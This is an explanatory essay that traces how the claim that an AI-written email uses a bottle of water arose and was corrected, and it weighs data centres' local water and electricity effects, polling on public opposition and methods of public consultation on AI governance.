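*Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) estimated that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, needed 500 ml of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses. Shaolei Ren, the engineer who has pressed companies to publish their water use, was one of the four researchers.

They counted two kinds of water. On-site water evaporates to cool the data centre, and off-site water is what power stations consume to supply its electricity. Both depend on how much energy a response takes, measured in watt-hours (Wh). A 10-watt bulb uses one watt-hour in six minutes. The calculation is:

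water = server energy × (on-site rate + overhead × off-site rate)

For Microsoft's average American data centre, the on-site rate was 0.55 ml per Wh and the off-site rate was 3.142 ml per Wh. The building drew 1.17 units of electricity for every unit its servers used. Li and colleagues assumed that a response of 150 to 300 words took 4 Wh, which gives 4 × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142), or 16.9 ml. Of that, 2.2 ml evaporated at the data centre and 14.7 ml at power stations. A bottle would cover about 30 responses. A response took 47.5 ml in Washington State but only 7.1 ml in Ireland.

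On 18 September 2024 the *Washington Post* published a much higher figure. In *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, Verma and Tan reported Ren's calculation that GPT-4 used 519 ml of water and 140 Wh of electricity to write a 100-word email at an average American data centre. They warned that the exact burden was "nearly impossible to quantify".

Dividing 519 ml by 140 Wh gives about 3.7 ml per Wh, which matches the sum of the paper's on-site and off-site rates. So the water rates had hardly changed since the GPT-3 estimate, but the energy had risen 35-fold. At 3.7 ml per Wh, a response that takes 4 Wh uses about 15 ml, and one that takes 0.3 Wh uses about 1 ml. Whether writing an email uses a bottle of water therefore depends almost entirely on whether it takes 140 Wh.

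Other outlets soon dropped the conditions attached to the figure. FlowingData's *Energy used to generate an email with AI* (2024) kept the reference to GPT-4 but said the whole bottle was used to cool data centres. At the paper's rates, cooling used only about 77 ml. The mistake was easy to make because the *Post*'s body text describes only cooling. However, the writer Andy Masley says the article made clear that much of the water was used off site.

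Crouse (2024) left the model and the length of the email out of the headline, *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*, and added that such water use can worsen droughts. Fresh Water News' *Briefly* told readers in Colorado that a study had "found" the figure, although the paper the *Post* cited has no calculation for GPT-4. Futurism repeated a projection that ChatGPT would use 435 million litres of water a year if one in ten working Americans had it write an email each week.

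Thier (2025), in *California wildfires raise alarm on water-guzzling AI like ChatGPT*, changed a tenth of "working Americans" to a tenth of "U.S. residents" but kept the figure of 16 million people, which is about half the correct number for residents. *Fortune* first ran the article in September 2024 and ran it again in January 2025 with the wildfires in the headline, though the article's text never mentions them. On social media, people repeated the claim about writing an email as a claim about any prompt.

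### Where the 140 watt-hours came from

The *Post* did not explain the energy figure, but Ren's group published a similar one three months later. Shumba, Tshekiso and colleagues (2024), in *A Water Efficiency Dataset for African Data Centers*, assumed that GPT-4 used 232 Wh to write an email of 250 tokens, the pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. At that rate, 140 Wh would produce about 150 tokens, a plausible length for a 100-word email.

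They took the 232 Wh from EcoLogits, a free calculator made by the French non-profit GenAI Impact. In an email quoted in Sentient's *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, Ren has since confirmed that the 2024 estimate also relied on EcoLogits. Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy* got a similarly high result in 2025 from the calculator, which gave 55 Wh for a single tweet written by GPT-4, with a warning that estimates for closed models were less precise.

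EcoLogits had to estimate because OpenAI does not publish GPT-4's size or energy use. Its co-founder Caroline Jean-Pierre explains the method in Lucks (2025), *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models*. The team measured open models, found that energy per token rose linearly with the number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and used leaks to apply this relationship to closed models.

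GPT-4 was well outside the range of models the team could measure. For the same 250-token email, EcoLogits estimated 2.62 Wh for Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and 232 Wh for GPT-4, based on an assumed 1,760 billion parameters. The energy estimate for GPT-4 was almost 90 times as high, although its assumed size was only 25 times as large. Shumba and colleagues warned that estimates for large closed models might be less accurate.

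The calculator also assumed that a server answered one request at a time. In practice, companies process many requests together, known as batching, which spreads the energy use across them. Shumba and colleagues defended the assumption on the reasonable grounds that companies need spare servers to reply quickly at busy times, and those servers may be far from full the rest of the day. They cited measurements of an older Llama model that used 9.4 Wh for a medium-length request without batching and still more than 4 Wh with it. For Llama-3-70B, the EcoLogits figure was lower than the 10 Wh they derived from another study's measurements. These comparisons gave them some reason to think the calculator's estimates were conservative, but the measurements came from models far smaller than GPT-4.

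The newer EcoLogits formula, as Haverford College applies it, assumes that a server handles 64 requests together. That helps explain why the calculator's estimates have fallen so much.

Simple arithmetic should have raised doubts about the claim in 2024. Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, points out that the servers running GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts. An email that took 140 Wh would therefore occupy an entire server for 50 seconds, but a server answers in a few seconds and handles many people's requests at once.

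OpenAI's prices provide the other check on the *Post*'s figure of 140 Wh for a 100-word email. In *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*, OpenAI employee hauntsaninja (2025) calculates that this much electricity would cost about 0.84 cents, while OpenAI charged at most 0.12 cents for the email. The comparison uses prices for GPT-4o, a cheaper model than the one the *Post* described. But hauntsaninja adds that prices had fallen sixfold since GPT-4's launch, so the email would have cost at most about 0.72 cents even then. At either price, if the email had used 140 Wh, OpenAI would have lost money on electricity alone.

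Masley explained the error differently. He thought Ren had multiplied a measurement of Llama-3-70B by the ratio of GPT-4's size to Llama's, without accounting for the fact that GPT-4 probably uses only some of its parameters for each token. But Ren's email suggests he relied on EcoLogits, which did account for this. Masley's estimate that the bottle figure was 50 to 250 times too high depends partly on his explanation, so it is less reliable than the checks on servers and prices.

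### Why the newer figures are so much lower

| Task | Energy | Water | Off-site water included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 response of 150–300 words (Li and colleagues) | 4 Wh | 16.9 ml | Yes |
| GPT-4 email of 100 words (Verma and Tan) | 140 Wh | 519 ml | Yes |
| Average ChatGPT query (Sam Altman, June 2025) | 0.34 Wh | 0.32 ml | Not explained |
| Median Gemini text prompt (Google, May 2025) | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 ml | No |
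| Mistral response of 400 tokens (July 2025) | Not given | 45 ml | Yes |

Google's figure comes from Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, which also collects the figures from Altman and the French company Mistral. The researchers measured the power that Google's servers drew while answering prompts to Gemini, the company's chatbot, and also counted the energy used by idle machines kept in reserve and by cooling. The median prompt used about as much electricity as a 100-watt television does in nine seconds.

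The lower figures partly reflect real progress. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly because of better models. That implies about 8 Wh in May 2024, four months before the *Post*'s article, or about 30 ml of water at the *Post*'s rate. If GPT-4 was similar, the bottle figure was about 17 times too high when it appeared, a much smaller error than the thousandfold one that hauntsaninja calculated using a newer model.

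The companies' figures are also low because they leave out some water. Google counted only the water its data centres evaporate. Altman gave no method, but his figures imply just under 1 ml per Wh. That is close to Google's on-site rate and far below the 3.7 ml per Wh behind the *Post*'s number, so he probably also left out the water used by power stations. Adding that water for Gemini, at 3.1 to 4.5 ml per Wh, brings the total to about 1.0 to 1.3 ml.

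Researchers also disagree about which water to count at power stations. Li and colleagues included water that evaporates from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, which is why Washington State's figure is so high. Masley estimates that this evaporation accounts for about half of the off-site water in the United States, and most of it would occur whether or not a data centre bought the electricity.

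Google's choice of a median also makes its figure lower. Most prompts use little energy and a few use a lot, so the average is higher than the median. Google also ranked its models rather than individual prompts. It calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ordered the models from lowest to highest, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. Suppose that 60% of prompts went to a small model averaging 0.24 Wh and 40% to a large one averaging 3 Wh. Google would report 0.24 Wh, but the average prompt would use more than 1.3 Wh. The median is a fair guide for someone who asks short questions, but multiplying it by the number of prompts could badly underestimate Gemini's total energy use.

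Response length explains some of the remaining gap. Mistral's figure of 45 ml was for a 400-token response, which is considerably longer than a short email. It came from a life-cycle assessment, done with the French environmental agency, that also counted indirect water. But 45 ml is still more than 30 times the Gemini total with off-site water included, so length alone can't explain the difference, and the companies haven't published enough to identify the other causes.

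Ren now accepts that the bottle figure is out of date. He told Sentient that it was the best estimate possible with the information then available, but that it "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today's optimized systems". In correspondence with Masley, he put the average chatbot response at about 15 ml, including off-site water. At the *Post*'s ratio of water to energy, that would take about 4 Wh, far more than Google's median. Dividing the *Post*'s 519 ml by Google's 33-fold improvement also gives a figure close to 15 ml. If Ren reached his estimate that way, any error in the 2024 figure would carry over into the new one. Sentient reports that EcoLogits now gives 6.11 ml, slightly more than a teaspoon, for an email written with ChatGPT 5.5.

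### Whether outsiders can trust the companies' figures

Ren objected strongly to Google's estimate of "five drops" of water per prompt. "They're just hiding the critical information," he told The Verge, according to a PC Gamer article with that quote as its title. His main complaint was that Google had left out off-site water, an omission that *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, also notes. Google then compared its on-site figure with his group's total for on-site and off-site water, using the top of the group's range, 50 ml, instead of the American average of 16.9 ml.

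Critics also say that nobody outside Google can check the result properly. Analytics Insight's *Google's New Study Claims Gemini AI is Eco-Friendly* reports the complaint that Google did not disclose the prompts' length or token counts. Readers therefore can't tell whether the median prompt is a one-line question or a request for a page of text. Altman's figure is even harder to assess, and Elsworth and colleagues criticise it for its lack of a stated method. According to Fortune (2026), the figure also predates GPT-5.

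In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, Masley replies that Google stated clearly which water it was counting, and that anyone can add the rest with simple arithmetic. He gets 1.6 ml per prompt, or 32 drops, after rounding the energy up to 0.3 Wh. He agrees that Google's comparison with Ren's work was misleading, but he criticizes The Verge for telling readers that Google had left water out but not how much.

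Google was wrong to call its method "the most complete view" of AI's footprint, because it left out most of the water. Including that water gives a total of several times a quarter of a millilitre per prompt, which is still very little. Masley puts the average American's total water footprint, including food and electricity, at about 1,600 litres a day. Adding 1% to that would take more than 10,000 Gemini prompts at the figure that includes off-site water, or about 1,000 at Ren's 15 ml. If each prompt did use a bottle, it would take about 30 prompts.

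Outside estimates of energy use give the companies' numbers some support. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, from the independent research group Epoch AI, put a typical GPT-4o query at about 0.3 Wh, a tenth of an older, widely quoted estimate. AI Cost Lab, an online calculator, cites a 2026 study in the journal *Joule* with a median of 0.31 Wh for leading models. However, outsiders still have to guess how large the closed models are and how fully companies load their servers, and similar guesses went wrong in 2024. A company could settle much of the dispute by publishing its average as well as its median, along with token counts and off-site water use.

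### Agents, long answers and video

The small figures all describe short exchanges. AI Cost Lab estimates that queries involving long documents or extended reasoning use about 3.9 Wh or more. At the *Post*'s rate, 3.9 Wh would take roughly 14 ml of water. Ren's 15 ml could therefore be about right for someone who mostly uses a chatbot for such work.

AI agents use far more water than a single prompt because they call a model repeatedly while they work. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison discussed an estimate that compared the energy used by coding agents to one run of a dishwasher or a day's use of a refrigerator. If a dishwasher run takes about 1,000 Wh, that much electricity would cover more than 3,000 short prompts and use about 3.7 litres of water on and off site, enough to fill seven bottles. A programmer who reads that a prompt uses only five drops could seriously underestimate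 the water used in an afternoon's work with agents.

Google's median covers only text prompts, so it can't be used to estimate how much water it takes to generate a video. The same conversion from energy to water works for any task whose energy use is known, including video generation and long coding tasks. At the *Post*'s rate, a task that takes about 135 Wh uses a full bottle. Whether a particular video uses that much depends on its length, its resolution and the model that makes it.

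Li and colleagues expected total water use to keep rising even as each request used less, because people would use AI more and for bigger tasks. In eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls AI Water Usage Claims ‘Totally Insane’*, Altman dismisses the claims about water but says it is fair to worry about AI's total energy use.

### Why the figure spread, and whether corrections worked

People can picture a bottle of water, but few know how much energy 140 Wh is. Masley told Sentient that for most people this was probably the first story they had seen about a computer using water. They had nothing to compare it with, such as the water used by a web search or an hour of television, so half a litre for an email sounded alarming.

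The claim also made each user feel responsible, because anyone can decide not to send the next prompt, while national water use seems like other people's problem. Masley describes one of the most popular TikTok videos on the subject, which told viewers to avoid ChatGPT because each prompt uses a bottle of water. The figure gave people who already disliked AI a respectable reason not to use it. Sentient adds that the companies' secrecy and the fights over data centres had left many people ready to believe the worst.

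Readers also had good grounds to trust the source. The *Post* is a major newspaper, and Ren is an expert on this subject. Later writers could cite the *Post*, and then one another, without anyone checking the energy figure. Indiana University included the bottle claim and the 140 Wh figure in a fact sheet. By Masley's account, even the fact-checking site Snopes repeated the claim in January 2025. This pattern resembles the availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein described.

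The corrections were slower and harder to retell. The OpenAI employee's rebuttal appeared less than four months after the *Post*'s article, but the employee had an obvious interest in the matter. Google, whose measurements followed in August 2025, was also defending its own product. Ren's statement in 2026 was harder to dismiss, because he had made the original estimate and still worried more than Masley did about AI's overall water use.

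The claim has continued to appear in print after all of them. Masley lists *Newsweek* among the outlets that repeated it in February 2026. In July he said in an interview that it "has stuck" (Bateman and Masley, 2026, *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?*). *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), a research paper from September, repeats the older estimate of 500 ml for 10 to 50 "AI responses" without saying that it was for GPT-3 responses.

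The claim's continued repetition shows that the corrections failed to reach many writers, but it doesn't show what readers believe. Some readers may have seen a correction and changed their minds without posting about it. Others may accept the new figure and still avoid chatbots, because water was never their main objection. An experiment could separate these groups by showing some people Ren's statement, then asking everyone how much water a prompt uses and whether they would support a data centre nearby.

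## What data centres do to local water and power, and what the public believes

Some public opposition to data centres rests on false or exaggerated claims about water, but much of it does not. American data centres use a tiny share of the country's water but a fast-growing share of its electricity, and in one poll nearly three times as many people worried most about electricity costs as about water. Fear of water shortages can also be reasonable in counties where water is already scarce.

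### The national totals

The most thorough public estimates come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which does research for the US Department of Energy. In the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated how much equipment companies had installed and how much power each kind drew, then added cooling and other overheads. They estimated that US data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 (a terawatt-hour is a trillion watt-hours), or 4.4% of the country's electricity. The sites themselves consumed an estimated 66 billion litres of water, and the power stations supplying them nearly 800 billion more.

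Andy Masley's figure of 0.2% of national freshwater consumption is for the same year. Willison quotes the calculation, which divides data centres' 200–250 million gallons a day by a national total of 132 billion. The laboratory's figures for water used on site and at power stations add up to about 630 million gallons a day, or nearly 0.5%, while on-site water alone is less than 0.04%. Masley's figure may leave out evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. *Empire of AI is wildly misleading* (Masley, 2025) puts this evaporation at two-thirds of the total in similar studies, and removing two-thirds of the laboratory's total leaves about 210 million gallons a day. Jonathan Koomey, who worked on the laboratory's report, told WIRED he was increasingly convinced that nobody should count power stations' water against data centres, because people don't usually count it against other industries.

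The share is tiny on any of these counts, and AI accounted for only part of it. Masley's figures imply that AI used about 5% of data centres' water in 2023. That estimate is probably too low, because about 14% of the servers running in 2024 had AI chips, and such servers generally draw more power than ordinary ones.

Electricity is a bigger problem. Shehabi and colleagues projected that data centres would use 6.7–12% of US electricity in 2028. In the laboratory's update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that the share was 4.7% in 2024 and give a central forecast of 11.8% for 2030, with a range of 9.5–15.3%. They expect AI servers to use 55% of data centres' electricity by then, or a little over 60% including the cooling and other overheads typical of AI sites. Data centres would account for about a third of the growth in US electricity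 demand between 2024 and 2030. These forecasts depend heavily on how many chips companies buy. The International Energy Agency's forecast for 2030, published in early 2025, was about a third lower.

### Why a small national share can be a large local one

Taking water from a river in Georgia has no effect on supplies in Oregon, whereas carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. Ren (2026) makes this point in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers*, a set of slides on the Vermont legislature's website, by saying that there is no "national reservoir". Data centres mostly buy drinking water from municipal systems. The United States has about 50,000 of these systems, most of them small or medium-sized.

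An annual average can also obscure how much water a data centre uses on its peak day. Data centres that cool by evaporation need much more water in hot weather, and a utility has to build pipes and treatment plants big enough for that demand. Ren estimates that one large data centre, in a city of about 70,000 people, used about 6.5 times its average on its peak day. For a planned "zero-water" site in Wisconsin, the ratio was 30. A site with that ratio and an average of 100,000 gallons a day would need 3 million gallons on its peak day.

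Xylem, a water technology company, found that 40% of the world's data centres are in areas of high or extremely high water stress, according to The Information. The Information also cites a University of Texas study that found AI's share of the state's water demand could rise from 0.75% in 2025 to between 3% and 9% by 2040. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told WIRED that water use was "not a nationwide crisis" but would be a big problem in places already under stress.

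A data centre can use a large share of a town's water without harming the town. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, took about a quarter of the city's water in 2021, according to Fortune (2026). The city later had to replace a 75-year-old treatment plant and leaking pipes, which it said it would have needed to do even without Google. Masley reports in *More Perfect Union videos are wildly deceptive on data center water use* that Google's tax payments kept the resulting rise in household bills to 7.3% instead of 23%.

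### One county's water

Newton County, Georgia, has about 120,000 people and relies on a reservoir that only rain refills. *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door*, a July 2025 *New York Times* article by Tan, reports that a data centre like Meta's in the county typically takes around 500,000 gallons a day. Mike Hopkins, who runs the county's water authority, put Meta's share of the county's daily water use at about 10%, while Masley puts it at about 2%.

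Both percentages may describe the same amount of water. If 500,000 gallons is 10% of the total, the county uses 5 million gallons a day, and if it is 2%, the county uses 25 million. Tan's article reports that 6 million gallons a day would exceed the county's entire use, which supports the smaller total. But one of the three bodies that share responsibility for the county's water also produces drinking water for neighbouring communities, according to a City of Covington planning document. Masley may have compared the 500,000 gallons with all the water produced, and Hopkins with what local customers use.

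The complaint about future supply is stronger than either percentage suggests. Nine companies had recently applied to build data centres in the county, and the largest requests for water reached 6 million gallons daily. That is more than the county uses, though only about one part in 22,000 of the water Americans consume. "We just don't have the water," Hopkins said. The county was on course for a water deficit by 2030, and the upgrade that might prevent it would cost more than $250 million.

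Households will pay part of that cost. The mayor of one town in the county expected water rates to rise 33% in two years. Masley attributes the increases mainly to inflation and other pressures, but accepts that data centre expansion is one cause.

The county's best-known complaint is about the construction of Meta's data centre. Beverly and Jeff Morris live about 1,000 feet from the site, and their well water turned brown and their taps ran dry after construction began in 2018. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water* (2026) reports that they and three other families blame tree clearing, blasting and excavation for disturbing the aquifer. Meta says a study it commissioned found that groundwater flows away from their properties, and that the site takes its water from a local utility.

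At a congressional hearing, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez held up a jar of what she said was the couple's water and said that the only difference between it and clean water "is a data center". The exchange went viral. The families' claim concerns the construction of a site begun four years before ChatGPT came out, though viewers could easily have taken the jar as evidence of how much water AI uses. If the families are right, a warehouse built the same way might have done the same damage. The families would still deserve compensation, and other towns would have good reason to test their wells before letting anyone dig.

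### Saving water can take more electricity

Many data centres get rid of heat by passing warm water through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates. Newer sites increasingly recirculate liquid through closed pipes, which can cut their freshwater consumption by 50–70%, according to The Information. The first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater complex in Wisconsin needs only about four Olympic swimming pools of water a year.

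But cooling without evaporation often uses more electricity. Ren warns that this adds to the strain on the grid during summer peaks, and quotes an industry figure that cooling with water cuts electricity demand by 25–35% at those times. Generating the extra electricity also uses water. A county with a shrinking reservoir may still be right to require dry cooling, but evaporation may do less harm where water is plentiful and electricity is short.

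The effect on household electricity bills depends largely on who pays for the new power lines and power stations. If a utility spreads the cost over all its customers, households help pay for a line built for one company. If the data centre pays its full share, its heavy use can help cover the grid's fixed costs. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) cites an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The analysis found 130 transmission projects, approved in 2024 in seven states of the PJM grid region, whose only purpose was to connect private data centres. This count shows that the question of who pays arises in practice, but it doesn't show how much anyone's bill rose.

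### The error in *Empire of AI*

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a bestselling history of OpenAI that criticises the industry, contained one of the largest numerical errors in the debate over water. In 2019, during a long drought in Chile, Google proposed a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of greater Santiago with about 88,000 residents. MOSACAT, a group of local water activists, read Google's 347-page filing and found that the site could draw 169 litres of drinking water a second. Hao wrongly wrote that this was more than a thousand times as much water as the district's residents used.

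Masley checked the claim by calculating the residents' water use per person. Hao's source gave their total for 2019 as 5,097,946 litres, which is less than a fifth of a litre per person per day. People need about ten times that just to drink. Masley suspected that someone had confused litres with cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each.

Hao (2025) investigated with a Chilean collaborator, confirmed the error and took full responsibility for it. A government document had labelled cubic metres as litres. Google's maximum water use was 5.33 billion litres a year and the residents' use was 5.10 billion, so the ratio was 1.045 instead of 1,045. The corrected sentence reads that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

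Masley had called the original figure 4,500 times too high. A mistake over units accounted for a factor of 1,000, and the rest came from his forecast that the site would use about a fifth of its permitted maximum, as a Google site in The Dalles with a similar permit had done. Hao kept the maximum, arguing that researchers have not agreed on what discount to apply to an unbuilt site, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought a 48% increase. Both positions are defensible, and only the mistake over units was misinformation. Masley also preferred to compare the site with the whole water system, which serves about 650,000 people.

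| How the proposed site's water use compares | Result |
|---|---|
| With residents' use, in the wrong units | 1,045 times as much |
| With residents' use, in the right units | 1.045 times as much |
| With the whole water system's sales, at the permitted maximum | About 10% |
| With the whole water system's sales, at the use Masley expected | About 3% |

Hao also corrected the book's claim that AI could "consume" 1.1–1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The book's source, a paper by Li and colleagues, gave that figure for withdrawal, which includes water that power stations take from a river and put back. Consumption covers only water that does not return, and the paper put it at about a tenth as much. Hao changed the word to "use", which is accurate but vague, so many readers will still assume that none of the water returns.

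The activists had taken their number from Google's own filing, so their case did not depend on either mistake. A court ordered the company to reconsider how climate change might affect the aquifer, and WIRED reports that Google then halted the project. The correction removed the most shocking evidence for Hao's claim that the industry is seizing communities' resources, but did not settle whether the residents of Cerrillos should have had more say over a site that could have drawn as much water as all of them combined.

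### What people tell pollsters

Americans became much more worried about AI's effect on the environment in the year to July 2026. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 3,424 adults by the Associated Press, NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute. It found that 53% were extremely or very concerned, up from 41% in 2025. The share who thought AI would do the environment more harm than good rose from 33% to 47%. Concern among people aged 18 to 29 rose from 38% to 60%. The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 2.2 points, so changes this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The pollsters finished in July, so the extinction warnings of September did not cause the rise, although the results came out a week after them.

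Only about three in ten Americans were as concerned about meat production or air travel, according to Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. Meat production plainly uses more water than AI today, since WIRED notes that a single burger takes more than 400 gallons. But the question asked about concern rather than water use, and people may reasonably worry more about an industry that could double its share of the country's electricity in six years.

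Most people also say they don't want a data centre nearby. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports a Gallup survey in which seven in ten opposed one, including 48% strongly, while 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Reuters (2026) found that 57% would oppose a data centre in their community, 14% were happy to have one, and the rest gave neither answer. Half of Republicans and two-thirds of Democrats were opposed.

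The reasons people give for worrying about data centres depend on the options a poll offers. Issues & Insights (2026) listed six possible effects of a large data centre nearby and asked which would worry people most. Higher electricity costs came first with 37%, followed by strain on the grid with 21%, while water use got 13%. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports a September poll by the *New York Times* and Siena in which 32% named water or the environment as their biggest concern. That category also covers issues ranging from wildlife to pollution, so the 32% can't be compared directly with the 13% for water use alone. Another 21% named the effect on local communities and resources, and 18% a general distrust or dislike of AI.

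Many people also see benefits. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026), 25% thought data centres were mostly good for local jobs and 15% thought they were mostly bad. More people also thought they were good for local tax revenue than bad. But 38% thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, while 6% thought they were mostly good.

These polls measure worry, and people can worry about water without holding any false belief about it. To find out how much of the opposition is based on false beliefs, pollsters would also have to ask people how much water they think a data centre uses.

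### Whether better-informed people object less

*Data Centers* (2026), a poll by the Rainey Center, an advocacy group, offers some evidence that facts can reduce opposition. When voters learned that modern data centres recycle their water and reuse it for up to a decade, net support rose by 31 points. This could mean that support rose by about 16 points and opposition fell by about 15. Half of that effect, if it lasted, would be large enough to change the outcome of a local vote.

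But the poll tested a favourable message more than it tested knowledge. Voters learned that data centres save water, but not that this can require extra electricity. In a real dispute, they would also hear from the other side. The message also isn't true of every site. Google said it had built its data centre in Douglas County, Georgia, to be able to run entirely on recycled water, but WSB-TV reports that only about 17% of the water went back to the supply and 366 million gallons evaporated. Both can be true, because a site can take in recycled water and then evaporate most of it.

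The same poll found that 61% of voters wanted Congress to turn the companies' voluntary pledge into law, while only 15% thought the pledge was enough. Some better-informed people may therefore stop opposing data centres themselves and ask for stricter conditions on them. A fairer experiment would give people accurate figures for water, electricity and tax revenue at a particular site, including the unfavourable ones.

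### Secrecy and the fight over exaggeration

Companies cause some of the errors they complain about by hiding how much water they use. When a newspaper asked for Google's water figures, the city of The Dalles sued the paper, arguing that the figures were a trade secret, and Google funded the lawsuit. After the case, Google began publishing its data centres' annual water use. Other companies still use non-disclosure agreements to conceal even basic facts about a project, and some applicants in Newton County used aliases. Without records of actual use, reporters and residents often rely on permits, which state only the maximum allowed.

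Public bodies' own mistakes add to the confusion. In Fayette County, Georgia, residents noticed low water pressure, and the utility found two large connections feeding a data centre campus. One had been installed without the utility's knowledge, and the other wasn't linked to the developer's account. E&E News' *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* reports that the developer had used nearly 30 million gallons without initially paying for it. In *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026), the county tried to correct misinformation about the project and admitted that its own unclear letter had caused misunderstandings about how much water the developer was allowed to use.

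Exaggeration makes complaints like theirs easier to dismiss. The leaders of an industry group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, wrote that data centres' water use was minimal and "less than America's golf courses". The comparison is true nationally, as golf courses use 531 billion gallons a year, more than twice what data centres consumed in 2023 even with power stations included. But one of the writers, the former senator Kyrsten Sinema, was promoting a data centre in Arizona where residents were worried about water, and a national comparison does not show whether their own supply would be enough.

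Other defenders of data centres question the protesters' honesty. The Intercept's *The Race to Build AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the investor Kevin O'Leary called opponents of his 40,000-acre project in drought-stricken northern Utah "misinformed" and "bused in". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that "foreign-sourced dark money" funded some of the opposition, according to Heatmap. Foreign money seems unlikely to explain the opponents' view, since half of Republicans share it.

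Masley is far more careful than that, but he also overreaches. In his article on More Perfect Union's videos, he says repeatedly that no data centre's normal operations have raised water costs anywhere, then says that data centres have contributed to higher bills in Newton County. The exception may be small, but a town considering a data centre needs to hear about cases like it.

Exaggeration has not so far discredited the opposition with the public, since concern grew in the same months that Hao and others were issuing corrections. It may do more harm in negotiations, where a council that thinks only about water could win a promise of dry cooling and forget to ask who will pay for the power lines. Dismissal of local concerns is probably the more serious risk for the towns, because the people dismissing them include developers and federal officials with influence over what gets built.

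### Limits on building

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that many cities and counties have imposed moratoriums on data centres or rewritten their zoning codes. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a pause of up to a year in state environmental permits for data centres, exempting applications that officials had already judged complete. Georgia's legislators voted to repeal tax incentives for the industry, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill. The Trump administration, by contrast, has told federal agencies to approve projects faster.

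Support for limits is wider than support for a ban. In an Associated Press and NORC poll, about six in ten Americans favoured limiting the number of new data centres, and most also wanted the centres to pay for grid upgrades. In the *New York Times* and Siena poll, 56% of voters favoured limits and 38% favoured a complete ban on further construction. During New York's pause, state officials are to prepare a general environmental impact statement on data centres. If they require companies to disclose peak demand as well as annual averages, councils will have better figures than Newton County had.

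## How the public could inform the governance of advanced AI

Polls show that most Americans want AI companies to slow down and that most would object to a data centre nearby. The polls show much less about what people would give up to get what they want. Someone who chooses "pause" in a survey hasn't had to say how long the pause should last, who should pay for it or what evidence would justify ending it. Governments can put these harder questions to a smaller group and give its members expert advice, time and a chance to argue with one another. Several organisers have done this for AI since 2023, but hardly any asked about the dangers of the most advanced systems.

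*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) argues that Americans urgently want action on AI but don't trust either the government or the industry to take it. Rose expects public involvement to ease people's anxiety and make them more willing to adopt AI. It could also do the opposite, and a government that consults people mainly to calm them will be tempted to ignore answers it doesn't want.

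### Five ways to ask

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive a briefing and discuss it, and usually compares them with a control group that did not deliberate. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot to reflect the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and write recommendations. Governments more often hold meetings with stakeholders (organisations with an interest in the subject) or invite written comments.

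| Method | Who takes part | What a government can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample of the public, often 1,000 people or more | What people think now, and how many think it | What they would think if they knew more |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often a few hundred people | How views on set proposals change after briefing and discussion | What people would have proposed themselves |
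| Citizens' assembly | Often 40 to 150 people chosen by lot | What a varied group recommends after days of work, and why | Precise percentages for the whole population |
| Stakeholder meeting | Companies, professions, campaigners and officials | How a rule would work in practice, and which compromises these groups would accept | What people outside these groups want |
| Written consultation | Anyone who replies | Detailed evidence, legal problems and arguments | How common any view is |

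Officials can go wrong by using one method of consulting the public to answer a question that needs a different method. For example, if 9,000 of 10,000 written replies oppose a rule because a campaign sent its supporters a form letter, the government can't infer that 90% of the public opposes the rule. The replies do show that the campaign is well organised, and the letter may contain a good argument.

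A dispute in Colorado shows how stakeholder meetings can leave out the views of the wider public. In 2024 the state passed a law requiring AI developers to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing* describes how a task force on the law split into public interest groups and technology industry groups that agreed on little. Legislators could learn from this that no amendment was likely to satisfy both sides, but not what Coloradans outside these groups would want.

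Some surveys fall between an ordinary poll and a deliberative one. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefed Americans on the main concerns over AI and two general approaches to regulation before asking what they thought of specific proposals. Many needed the briefing, since 35% had read or heard little or nothing about those concerns.

A government can also combine methods. The British inquiry behind *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* used polling, deliberative research, stakeholder meetings and an open call for evidence. Using several methods costs more, but it lets officials check whether an argument that dominates the written replies matters to patients.

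### How selection by lot works

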